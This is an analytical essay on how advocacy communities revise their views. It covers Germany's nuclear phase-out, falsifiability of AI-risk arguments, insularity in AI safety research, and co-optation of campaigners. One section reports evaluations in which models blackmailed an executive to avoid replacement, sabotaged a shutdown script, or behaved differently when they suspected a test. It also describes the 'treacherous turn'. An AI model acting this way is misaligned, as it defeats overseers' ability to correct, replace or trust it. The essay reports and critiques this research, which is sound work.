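The opponents had several reasons, and climate change bears on them differently. They argued that an accident could make a region uninhabitable for generations, and that calculations of its probability deserve little trust. They also argued that waste burdens people who get none of the electricity. Dollars & Sense's *Dear Dr. Dollar* (2017) notes that some of the waste will stay hazardous for tens of thousands of years, and objects that Germany let its utilities pay €23.6 billion to end their responsibility for storing it, a sum that may not be enough.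 Opponents argued too that civilian programmes spread the means to make bombs. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The cost objection to nuclear power has grown stronger over time. Flamanville 3 in France joined the grid in 2024, twelve years late and at about four times its original budget, while solar and wind power became much cheaper. Opponents can therefore argue that climate change is itself a reason not to build reactors, since the same money would cut emissions sooner elsewhere. This argument does respond to new circumstances, but it applies only to new reactors. An existing reactor is cheap to run, and closing it early saves none of the money spent on building it.

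### Germany's phase-out

In Germany, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a phase-out of nuclear power around 2000, but Angela Merkel's government later extended the reactors' lives. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, her government shut eight of the seventeen reactors at once and scheduled the last to close in 2022.

To estimate what this cost, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, they used it to predict each German plant's output from 2010 to 2017 with and without the reactor closures. On average, the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 TWh of the replacement, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3.

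Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Valuing each death at $7.9 million gives $8.7 billion, most of a total cost of $12.2 billion a year. The rest was mainly climate damage and the higher cost of running fossil-fuel plants. They estimated the benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion.

The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), gives a lower range, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The widely quoted $12 billion comes from the working paper. At 2017 exchange rates it is about €11 billion, well above the top of the published range. The working paper also included lower estimates, which showed how uncertain the figure was. A second method, based on pollution monitors and counting only people within 20 kilometres of a plant, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3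 billion, about half the preferred estimate. Valuing each life at $3 million reduced the total to $6.4 billion.

Published death rates allow a rough check. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, and its nuclear rate includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. The table multiplies these rates by the changes in output that Jarvis and colleagues estimated, and treats the 6.2 TWh their estimates leave unaccounted for as brown coal.

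| Source | Change in output (TWh a year) | Deaths per TWh | Change in deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | +28.5 | 24.62 | +702 |
| Brown coal | +6.2 | 32.72 | +203 |
| Gas | +8.3 | 2.82 | +23 |
| Nuclear | −53.2 | 0.03 | −2 |

That makes about 930 extra deaths a year, before counting any from the imported electricity. If coal plants had generated all the imports, the figure would be nearly 1,200.

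A few of the factual disagreements about this sum barely matter, including whether official figures understate Chernobyl's death toll, as opponents often say. To cancel out the 930 deaths, nuclear power would have to kill about 17 people per terawatt-hour. The world's reactors have generated roughly 100,000 TWh, so at that rate their accidents would have killed some 1.7 million people. Even Alexey Yablokov's estimate of nearly a million deaths from Chernobyl, which most radiation scientists reject, is well short of that.

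The energy source that replaces the reactors matters far more. Wind and solar power are about as safe as nuclear, so if they had filled the gap, there would have been almost no extra deaths. Defenders of the phase-out can fairly say that they wanted coal plants closed too, and that the phase-out encouraged investment in renewables. To test the second point, Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the phase-out had greatly increased renewable output, and their estimate of its annual cost fell only to $10.4 billion. Renewable capacity did roughly double between 2010 and 2017, but Germany could have used the new capacity to close coal plants first, instead of reactors.

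Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Deaths per terawatt-hour leave out the people who had to abandon their homes around Fukushima, the waste and the risk of proliferation. Some people may also think it worse to lose a whole region at once than to lose the same number of lives scattered across a country. The ethics commission that Merkel appointed in 2011 described a disagreement of this kind among its members. Some rejected nuclear power categorically because they considered the worst case unacceptable at any probability, while others wanted to weigh its risks against those of the alternatives. Both groups nevertheless agreed on the phase-out.

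Jarvis and colleagues calculated that Germany's nuclear phase-out, at $12 billion a year, would break even only if it averted a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-sized accident in the country over 21 years. They cite an estimate that the world's reactors together have a 50 per cent chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4 per cent of those reactors, so its share of the risk over 21 years was about 1 per cent at most. Even at the bottom of the published cost range, the break-even chance is nearly 10 per cent. An opponent of nuclear power can accept all this evidence and still prefer the phase-out, but has to defend accepting several hundred deaths a year in exchange.

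It is hard to know how many opponents reasoned like that. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of German residents supported the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suspect that people notice a reactor accident much more readily than deaths from smokestack pollution, which no one can trace to a particular plant. This is plausible, but the survey doesn't show whether supporters had misjudged the deaths or cared about something else.

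The autumn of 2022 was a harder test, because Russia had cut off most of its gas supply to Germany. Germany brought coal plants back into service, and its Green ministers at first wanted to keep two of the last three reactors only as a reserve. Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered all three to run until April 2023, when they closed. WePlanet, a group that argues for nuclear power, blames the phase-out for keeping coal stations open longer than necessary. The charge of rigidity seems right about the order of closure. People who feared both climate change and reactors had good reason by then to close the coal plants first, and few of the arguments against building new reactors counted against doing so.

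### Groups that changed their position

Finland's Greens left coalition governments in 2002 and 2014 over decisions to allow new reactors. In May 2022 their party congress adopted a programme that accepted nuclear power as sustainable energy and supported easier licensing for small reactors. An organised group of science and technology enthusiasts within the party had argued for this for years. Finland was also building a deep repository for spent fuel, which weakened the objection about waste, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February had made imported energy look dangerous. Public support for nuclear power was rising too, so the party may have changed its position partly to win votes.

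The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has criticised reactor safety since the 1970s, changed its position less. Its 2018 report *The Nuclear Power Dilemma* found that more than a third of American nuclear plants were unprofitable or due to close. It estimated that replacing the plants at risk with gas could raise the power sector's carbon emissions by 4 to 6 per cent. The group therefore supported financial help for some struggling plants if they met strict safety standards. It had not concluded that reactors were safer, and its physicists kept criticising new designs.

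Both groups could revise one claim without giving up their reason for existing. The Finnish party grew out of a wider environmental movement whose founding protest was over a lake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists had always asked for safer reactors rather than none. Germany's Greens came partly out of the protests against reactors, so the same revision there would have meant telling founding members that much of their life's work had been a mistake. The Finnish members who disagreed also had a recognised place in the party and a congress that could vote. This does not prove that the revisions were right, and a group can change its view too easily as well as be too rigid. But if a group has no way to revise its view, an outsider can infer very little about the evidence from the fact that the view has stayed the same.

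### Can anything refute the claims about AI risk?

The central arguments about catastrophic risk from AI are older than large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with almost any goal would have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once people can no longer control it.

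The community has revised much of its thinking around these arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, thought in 2008 that a small project might leap far ahead of everyone else. Progress has instead taken enormous amounts of computing power and come through a long series of commercial products, and many researchers now expect a more gradual course. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced in 2020 that its main research effort had largely failed, and later turned to public communication and policy. Its conclusion about the danger stayed the same, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

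People disagree about whether one prediction failed. Bostrom imagined a machine that was told to make people smile and paralysed their faces into grins. Language models understand that this is not what anyone means, so critics conclude that the old worry about specifying human values was wrong. Defenders reply that the worry was always about what a machine would pursue. Bostrom's text supports them, since he wrote that the machine might well understand what its programmers had meant and do otherwise. Still, a central difficulty in much early work was putting human values into a form that a machine could use, and this now looks easier than many people expected.

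The founders of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, made the broader charge in their 2025 essay *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*. They have a commercial interest in the question, but the logical point doesn't depend on it. If a dangerous system would behave well until it was too late, good behaviour is no evidence of safety. If bad behaviour still counts as evidence of danger, the theory can only gain support.

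By the rules of probability, anyone who would become more confident that a model is dangerous after a test catches misbehaviour must become less confident after a clean result. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has dangerous goals, and expects a test to catch misbehaviour 40 per cent of the time if it does and 10 per cent if it doesn't. Catching misbehaviour should raise their estimate to 80 per cent, and a clean result should lower it to 40 per cent. The fall is smaller because a clean result was likely either way.

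In one of many such tests in 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared work of this sort to the ape-language research of the 1970s, which relied on striking anecdotes and used too few controls.

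Further tests partly undermined another result. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down mid-task. Two safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they made it clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the sabotage disappeared. Palisade then found that some other models still interfered after explicit instructions not to. So the claim that current models resist shutdown could be refuted, and people inside the community partly refuted one version of it.

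No experiment on a weaker system, however, can settle whether a far more capable one would kill everyone. The critics are right about that, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain, but not to treat the probability as negligible. The claim that such systems will be safe goes equally far beyond the evidence, and people have to decide what to build before a decisive test of either claim is possible.

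Good behaviour in tests has also become harder to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Researchers can partly check whether models behave better because they suspect a test, although to a critic the suggestion may sound like one more excuse for ignoring good behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to suspecting a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. If its behaviour had not changed, there would have been less reason to discount good behaviour in tests.

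## Insularity and how to measure it

New evidence changes a community's views only if its members hear about it and take it seriously. People who mostly work with, read and answer one another may keep a view because nobody they trust has challenged it. Some social scientists go further, claiming that groups which warn of dangers need an outside threat to stay together and choose which dangers to warn about to meet that need.

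### Why a group might need a danger

The best-known version of this argument is in *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They asked why Americans had become so afraid of pollution and nuclear power when they were living longer than before. They argued that every society ignores most of the dangers around it, and usually pays attention to those it can blame on somebody. Poor water was a constant hazard in fourteenth-century Europe, but it became a political issue when people accused Jews of poisoning the wells.

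Douglas and Wildavsky base their argument about protest groups on the fact that members of a voluntary group can leave whenever they like. If the members also distrust hierarchy, nobody has the authority to assign roles or settle quarrels, so the group treats everyone as equal and struggles to stay together. An outside danger gives members a reason to stay, and the bigger the danger, the stronger the reason. Douglas and Wildavsky called such groups sects and argued that they will therefore emphasise dangers that are global, irreversible and the fault of big business and government. The theory tries to explain why a group emphasises these dangers rather than others. Tansey and O'Riordan (1999) stress in *Cultural theory and risk*, a sympathetic review, that it does not treat the dangers as imaginary.

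The Clamshell Alliance, whose consensus rule nearly paralysed it, is one of the book's examples and fits the first part of the theory well. But its members fell out over how to fight the danger, so the danger did not hold them together. The Alliance also did not go looking for a threat, because the plan for a reactor at Seabrook came first. The Sierra Club, an old American conservation group, suits the theory better. Its traditional members worried that rapid growth would change the club, and they outvoted its leader, who left and founded the more egalitarian Friends of the Earth. The new group fought pollution, while the Sierra Club carried on with hikes and wilderness. But the people who cared most about pollution may simply have left to start a group that would fight it.

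The philosopher Ian Hacking, reviewing Douglas and Wildavsky's book for The New York Review of Books in September 1982, admired its question but thought its answer played down objective facts. It had compared fears of pollution with the food rules of the Hima, cattle herders in Uganda who believe that someone who drinks milk too soon after eating vegetables will contaminate the cows. Hacking pointed out that vegetables in a herder's stomach do not generally make cows sick, whereas most industrial pollutants cause discomfort or disease. He also cited a British government report on a plant that processed liquefied gas on an island in the Thames. The neighbours' fear hardly needed a sociological explanation, because the report put the chance of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand each year.

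Researchers later tried to test the theory with surveys. Karl Dake, who worked with Wildavsky, wrote a questionnaire to measure how egalitarian, hierarchical, individualist or fatalist a person was. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris gave it to 1,022 people in France and asked them about 20 social and environmental risks. The four outlooks explained at most 6 per cent of the variation in how they perceived the risks. Other surveys, mainly European, found about 5 per cent, and allowing for unreliable questionnaires raised this only to 7 per cent. Claire Marris and colleagues could place just 14 per cent of their respondents clearly in one of the four categories.

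Tansey and O'Riordan object that these surveys test individuals, while the theory concerns groups. The same person may argue one way in a campaign meeting and another way at work. The objection seems fair, but it leaves the theory with very little evidence. A better test would compare many groups facing the same hazard to see whether the looser, more equal ones emphasise larger dangers. Gross and Rayner proposed measures for this kind of research in 1985, such as how often members met, but admitted that collecting them would be extremely difficult.

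A successful test would show that agreement among a community's members is weak evidence for their warnings, but it would not show that any particular warning was false. Fear of a roof fall may hold a miners' union together even when the roof is unsafe. But if the miners would believe in the danger whether or not it was real, an outsider learns little from their belief and has to inspect the roof. Mine managers have their own social reasons to stay calm, so their confidence is no better as evidence.

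The theory doesn't fit AI safety well. Most AI safety organisations have salaries and managers, which keep staff in place without a common enemy. Many of the people who fear AI most have gone to work for the companies that build it, which members of a sect would be unlikely to do. But a community can still become closed because it is small, its members are in a hurry, or they get on well.

### A community with its own institutions

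Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, wrote the 2024 ethnography that found close-knit networks in AI safety. It describes the field around the time of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so it is already partly out of date. They argued that the field's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions reinforced one another. They describe a path in which a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce the risks from AI, and takes a job at a technology company while reading safety research on the forums in the evenings.

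Much of this also describes medicine, which has its own schools, journals and prizes. The worry is that the same people might pick the questions, recruit the researchers and judge the answers. Prizes can reduce that risk by attracting outside criticism. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a large funder of the field, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. This was a serious attempt to buy outside criticism, although the fund had set the questions itself. The fund collapsed along with its parent company two months later.

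More recent reporting describes a field that still relies largely on personal connections. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, says that he has to vet a stranger but can just message someone he knows. The AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers post their work, admits authors who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. David Krueger, an academic, has collected the reasons that researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

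There are good arguments for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have moved on. Peer review in machine learning is also often poor. And the community isn't shut to newcomers, since applications to MATS, its best-known training programme, rose about twentyfold in three years. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder is also a major funder of AI safety.)

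Insularity does harm when insiders miss something that outsiders already know. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. This complaint is much more useful than one about people dating their colleagues, because anybody can check it by comparing the papers. Somebody should check it, since the researchers making it work in a rival field and have an interest in getting the credit.

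### Counting collaborations

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

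Some collaboration within fields would happen by chance. If a fraction $p$ of authors work on safety and everybody picks collaborators at random, the share of ties inside a field is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is 50 per cent for two fields of equal size. If one field had 80 per cent of the authors, it would be 68 per cent, and an observed share of 83 per cent would be much weaker evidence of insularity.

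Roytburg and Miller also report that safety researchers kept 73.5 per cent of their collaborations inside safety, and ethics researchers kept 68.2 per cent inside ethics. These figures imply that for every 100 ties between two safety researchers, there were about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the two fields. The overall share of ties inside a field, 83 per cent, is higher than either field's own share because each tie between the fields counts against both of them but appears only once in the total. Since the two fields have similar numbers of ties, random mixing would have kept about 51 per cent of ties inside a field. The observed 83 per cent is roughly two-thirds of the way from that level to complete separation.

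Roytburg and Miller compared their network with two null models, which are randomly scrambled versions of the network, to see how much separation chance would produce. One kept every collaboration but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of collaborators but rewired who worked with whom. They ran each model 1,000 times, and fewer than one run in a hundred showed as much separation as the real network.

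Neither model accounts for how authors were labelled. The labels came from the keywords in authors' own papers, so writing a safety paper together makes both co-authors more likely to be labelled "safety". Suppose everyone writes two papers with random topics and random co-authors, and a coin toss settles the label of anyone who has written one of each. Co-authors would then share a label 62.5 per cent of the time, even with no preference for their own field. The right baseline is therefore above 51 per cent, though it's hard to say by how much. A better null model would shuffle the papers' topics and then relabel the authors.

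The labels also obscure people who work on both safety and ethics. In the network, 51 per cent of authors count as mixed, meaning that they matched keywords from both lists. By Roytburg and Miller's definitions, a pure safety author has no ethics keywords in any paper and a pure ethics author has no safety keywords, so the two cannot have written a paper together. Every tie between the two sides must therefore involve a mixed author, whom the calculation presumably assigned to one side. One keyword is enough to match a list, so many mixed authors may be specialists who once mentioned fairness. Still, "either safety or ethics" describes this network poorly.

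Roytburg and Miller's claim about bridges between the fields is weaker. In the abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the links to 5 per cent of papers. Their detailed results include a similar figure for authors: the best-connected 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But with the labels shuffled at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. As they removed up to 200 of the best-connected authors, the real and shuffled figures fell at almost the same rate. They still call cross-disciplinary work "structurally fragile" in the published version of July 2026. But a few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together, so the fragility seems to be mostly a feature of co-authorship.

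The distance between researchers also suggests a smaller divide than the headline does. Chains of up to five collaborations linked 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if labels were random. But such chains linked only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be linked this way to someone in safety than to someone else in ethics.

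Finally, the study's "safety" category is much broader than the community that worries about catastrophe. Its keywords included "explainability", "testing" and "validation", which must have brought in plenty of ordinary computer scientists, while the data left out preprints and forum posts. The choice of boundary also affects whether the divide is between two fields or within one. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. This would place most of AI ethics within AI safety, although they acknowledge that many safety researchers don't talk about their work that way. Roytburg and Miller have good evidence that people who study different topics coauthor papers with different people, but much less evidence about how closed the risk-focused community is.

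### Ties across institutions

Another map of the field, from 2026, looks far more open. Doctoral students in social science traced co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Over 95 per cent of the authors belonged to a single connected network, and universities, companies and nonprofits worked together a good deal. The students measured how much institutions favoured working with others of the same type, on a scale from 0 for random mixing to 1 for complete separation, and found a value of 0.087. The equivalent figure for Roytburg and Miller's two fields is about 0.66.

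Both results can be right, because they concern different boundaries. A university professor, a company researcher and a nonprofit evaluator can write papers together constantly without any of them ever working with an ethicist. In fact, a tight community whose members had spread out across many employers would produce exactly this pattern. Fewer than 10 per cent of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60 per cent of the quarter who most often linked other people together. Most of them had changed employers in mid-career. (The leading AI developers published the most papers but sat nearer the edge of the network than the top universities did.)

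The students are still checking their data. They chose the papers by hand, partly from community reading lists, to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, so the map can't show whom the canon leaves out. The papers average at least nine authors each, which makes it easy for everyone to end up connected. Universities may also look more central than they are, because fellows in nonprofit training programmes sometimes list their graduate school as their affiliation.

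Co-authorship cannot show whether people read work from outside their circle, but citations give better evidence of it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) used citations to study nearly 50,000 AI papers, sorted by funding, and did not look at safety in particular. It found that industry-funded papers cited one another about 2 per cent more often than papers with other kinds of funding did. That is a small effect to call insularity, and it could arise simply because companies fund research on similar subjects. Nobody seems to have published the same analysis for AI safety and AI ethics.

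### Unfamiliar methods and outside checks

A community can also be closed to certain kinds of evidence. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than researchers in governance or on the social side of AI. They also had a weaker preference than the social researchers for studying risks with human subjects over automated tests or simulations.

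Researchers can have good reasons to avoid human subjects. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study when a grant fell through, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Developers may also replace a model before a study of its users is finished. But *Studying People to Study AI* found no significant difference between disciplines in how much limits on time, money or access to participants held researchers back. Researchers on the social side reported being less hindered by uncertainty about how to use the methods, so unfamiliarity may explain more of the gap than resources do. With only 10 to 32 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a real difference in resources. Bo and colleagues also recruited mainly through a conference that brings the fields together, so they probably missed the most insular researchers.

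Outside criticism is even harder to measure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot in which one person coded ten alignment papers. None of them cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attack on its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. The pilot also had no comparison group, and independent replication is rare in much of science. People can also disagree about who counts as independent. The two Google DeepMind researchers who explained o3's sabotage of its shutdown script were outside the group that had reported it but belonged to the same community. They still found the problem, which suggests that insiders can be good critics when they disagree about something specific. They are less likely to notice an assumption they all share.

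### Nuclear policy experts

One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI*, a theoretical researcher, avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as women's work. *The "Consensual Straitjacket"* (2019), by Heather Hurlburt and colleagues at the American think tank New America, reports similar experiences among women who had worked on nuclear weapons, arms control and non-proliferation. In interviews, they described a small, mostly male field with a strong orthodoxy, in which a newcomer had to show she knew the technical jargon before anybody would listen to her ideas.

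Nuclear policy has better excuses for being closed than AI safety has. Much of the work needs a security clearance, and nobody can negotiate limits on warheads without knowing what the treaty terms mean. But an expert can need the vocabulary for her own work and still be wrong to use it as a test of who deserves a hearing. The study cannot say how common this was, since it relied on the memories of women who had mostly done well in the field. Junior men may have faced the same test, and women who gave up early might have told a worse story. (Nuclear think tanks also depend on a small number of donors, which could narrow the debate even if everyone in it were welcoming.)

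Military planning offers a clearer case of specialists missing something their own work required. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden examined why American planners had for decades estimated the damage from nuclear weapons by their blast and left out fire, which could destroy a larger area. Specialisation does not excuse the omission, because the planners' speciality was predicting what a bomb would destroy. They said fire was too unpredictable, but Eden traced the omission to early choices about what to study, which had given them experts and methods for blast but very little for fire.

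### Telling insularity from specialisation

Eden's case suggests asking whether outside knowledge bears on a specialist's claim, which a count of collaborations doesn't measure. A researcher who tests whether a model can write malicious code has little need of a social scientist. But if the same researcher claims that a chatbot can talk people into dangerous acts, someone on the project should know how to run an experiment on people.

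Counts of collaborations would be more informative alongside counts from other pairs of fields. If researchers in computer vision and in natural language processing also have 83 per cent of their collaborations within their own field, the split between safety and ethics is ordinary. The comparison fields should be similar in size to safety and ethics, and their problems should overlap about as much. Choosing them would involve some judgement, but less than deciding by intuition that 83 per cent is too high.

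An experiment could test whether readers rely on an author's reputation instead of checking the work. In a study published in 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve published papers by psychologists at prestigious departments and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and institutions. Editors and reviewers recognised three of the papers. Eight of the other nine were rejected, mostly for what reviewers described as serious flaws in method. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names, so the rejections may reflect inconsistent reviewing rather than bias against unknown authors and institutions. A similar experiment in AI safety could show forum readers the same criticism under a well-known insider's name, an unknown academic's name or no name. If readers rated it lower under the academic's name than under no name, they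 would be marking it down for coming from an outsider.

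## Co-optation by governments

A community can become less insular by working with outsiders, and government officials often have the most to offer. They can give campaigners advisory posts and access to secret information. Campaigners who accept may win changes that protest alone would not have won, or they may lend credibility to an unchanged policy.

### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

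Philip Selznick based his account of co-optation on research he did in the early 1940s at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), where he studied how the agency dealt with farmers. Congress had created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions, a policy they described as grass-roots democracy. Selznick concluded that the policy also protected the agency from local opponents.

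Selznick defined co-optation as bringing people into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence. In formal co-optation, the organisation only needs to look legitimate, so it can set up committees whose members share responsibility for its decisions without controlling them. Selznick's example was the local farmers' associations that helped to run the TVA's fertiliser trials. In informal co-optation, the organisation faces people who could seriously damage it, so it has to give them real influence over policy. It usually does so quietly, because admitting it would undermine its claim to be in charge.

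In the TVA's case, the state agricultural colleges and their allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful farm lobby, had the real influence. The TVA handed most of its farm programme to the colleges, and they changed the agency's policies. According to Selznick, it stopped keeping a broad strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership, and it sided with the colleges against the Soil Conservation Service, a federal rival. Its fertiliser programme favoured better-off farmers. In return, the TVA got the support of people who might otherwise have fought its dams and its public electricity business. *New Organizational Leadership*, which applies Selznick's idea to states that enlist private bodies in governing the world economy, warns that co-optation can shift leadership from one organisation to another.

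It is less clear that the TVA absorbed the colleges in response to a threat. One of its three original directors, Harcourt Morgan, was president of the University of Tennessee and a former dean of agriculture there, according to *Crisis Behind The TVA* in Invention & Technology. The colleges therefore had an ally on the board before the agency had a farm policy they could deflect. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the history, explains the agency's early development through conflicts within the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination".

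Selznick's theory is useful to campaigners because it links influence to threat. Members of an advisory committee will probably gain some influence if their resignation would embarrass a minister, but if nobody would notice it, they only share the blame for the government's decisions.

### Gamson's 53 groups

Selznick studied one agency, but in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) the sociologist William Gamson compared 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews the study and the long debate about it.

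Gamson used two measures of success. A group won acceptance if its antagonists came to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. It won new advantages if the people it claimed to serve gained something during the challenge or afterwards. Combining the two measures gives four outcomes, shown here with the number of groups in each.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
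| **Acceptance** | Full response: 20 | Co-optation: 5 |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption: 6 | Collapse: 22 |

Acceptance without new advantages counts as co-optation because the group's leaders gain standing while its constituents gain nothing. The leaders then risk losing that standing if they start making trouble again.

These figures make co-optation look rare, but they are poor evidence that acceptance usually brings results. Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 also won new advantages, compared with only 6 of the 28 that did not win acceptance. A group's strength may explain both its acceptance and its gains. Critics also complained that trade unions made up a large part of the sample, and once an employer recognises a union, a contract often follows. A campaign group on an advisory panel has no comparable right to bargain.

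Other objections concern the method. Morris Zelditch pointed out that the cases were not independent, since one group's success could depend on what happened to another. Several critics said that Gamson had not separated real gains from perceived ones, or shown that a group's actions had caused its gains. In the most damaging reanalysis, Jack Goldstone (1980) found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether it succeeded, and that broad national crises mattered instead. Other reanalyses largely supported Gamson, although Frey and colleagues (1992) also wanted a model that included outside constraints.

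This dispute matters more for Gamson's claims about which strategies work than for his four categories. Five cases of co-optation are too few to show what makes it likely. The categories are still useful for describing what a group received, though a group can receive different responses to different demands.

### The atomic scientists

The scientists who organised in 1945 mainly wanted civilians to control atomic energy at home and an international body to control it worldwide.

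That October, the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to run the new atomic commission and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists went to Washington to lobby against it. The bill stalled, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that put civilians in charge and encouraged the sharing of scientific information. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. As McMahon's bill went through the Senate, its section on the "dissemination" of information became one on its "control".

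The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, gave the scientists the civilian control they had sought by creating a commission of five civilians. It also set up a committee through which the armed forces could press their views, and required background investigations of the commission's employees. The scientists lost most of the openness they wanted, because the Act made nearly all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

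International control failed. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, helped to write an official American plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. Bernard Baruch took a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In Gamson's terms this looks like co-optation, since the government had accepted the scientists as advisers but their main international demand was not met. However, the American government could not have granted that demand by itself, and a more generous plan might also have failed.

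The advisory posts are a better test of co-optation. The Act created a General Advisory Committee of scientists, which Oppenheimer chaired from 1947. He later recalled that its members had concluded, with some melancholy, that the commission's main job was to provide "good atomic weapons and many atomic weapons". The American stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to about 300 in 1950. Members who had campaigned for international control of the bomb were now helping to expand the stockpile. One can defend this as a response to changed circumstances, because the talks had failed and the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb.

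In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman ordered the work to proceed. The committee's members had argued their case in secret, and their security clearances barred them from making most of it public. In 1950 the commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue because of an article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Four years later it revoked Oppenheimer's clearance, after a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb was part of the case against him.

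Selznick distinguished between sharing power and sharing only the responsibility for it. The advisers had some real power over how to build weapons, because officials needed their knowledge and often followed their advice. They shared only the responsibility for the decision on whether to build the hydrogen bomb. They gained access to decisions that no outsider could have influenced, but they gave up much of their freedom to appeal to the public, which was how they had beaten the May–Johnson bill.

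### The nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign had a simple demand. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped. Support reached up to 80 per cent in polls, and in the autumn of 1982 voters backed the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot.

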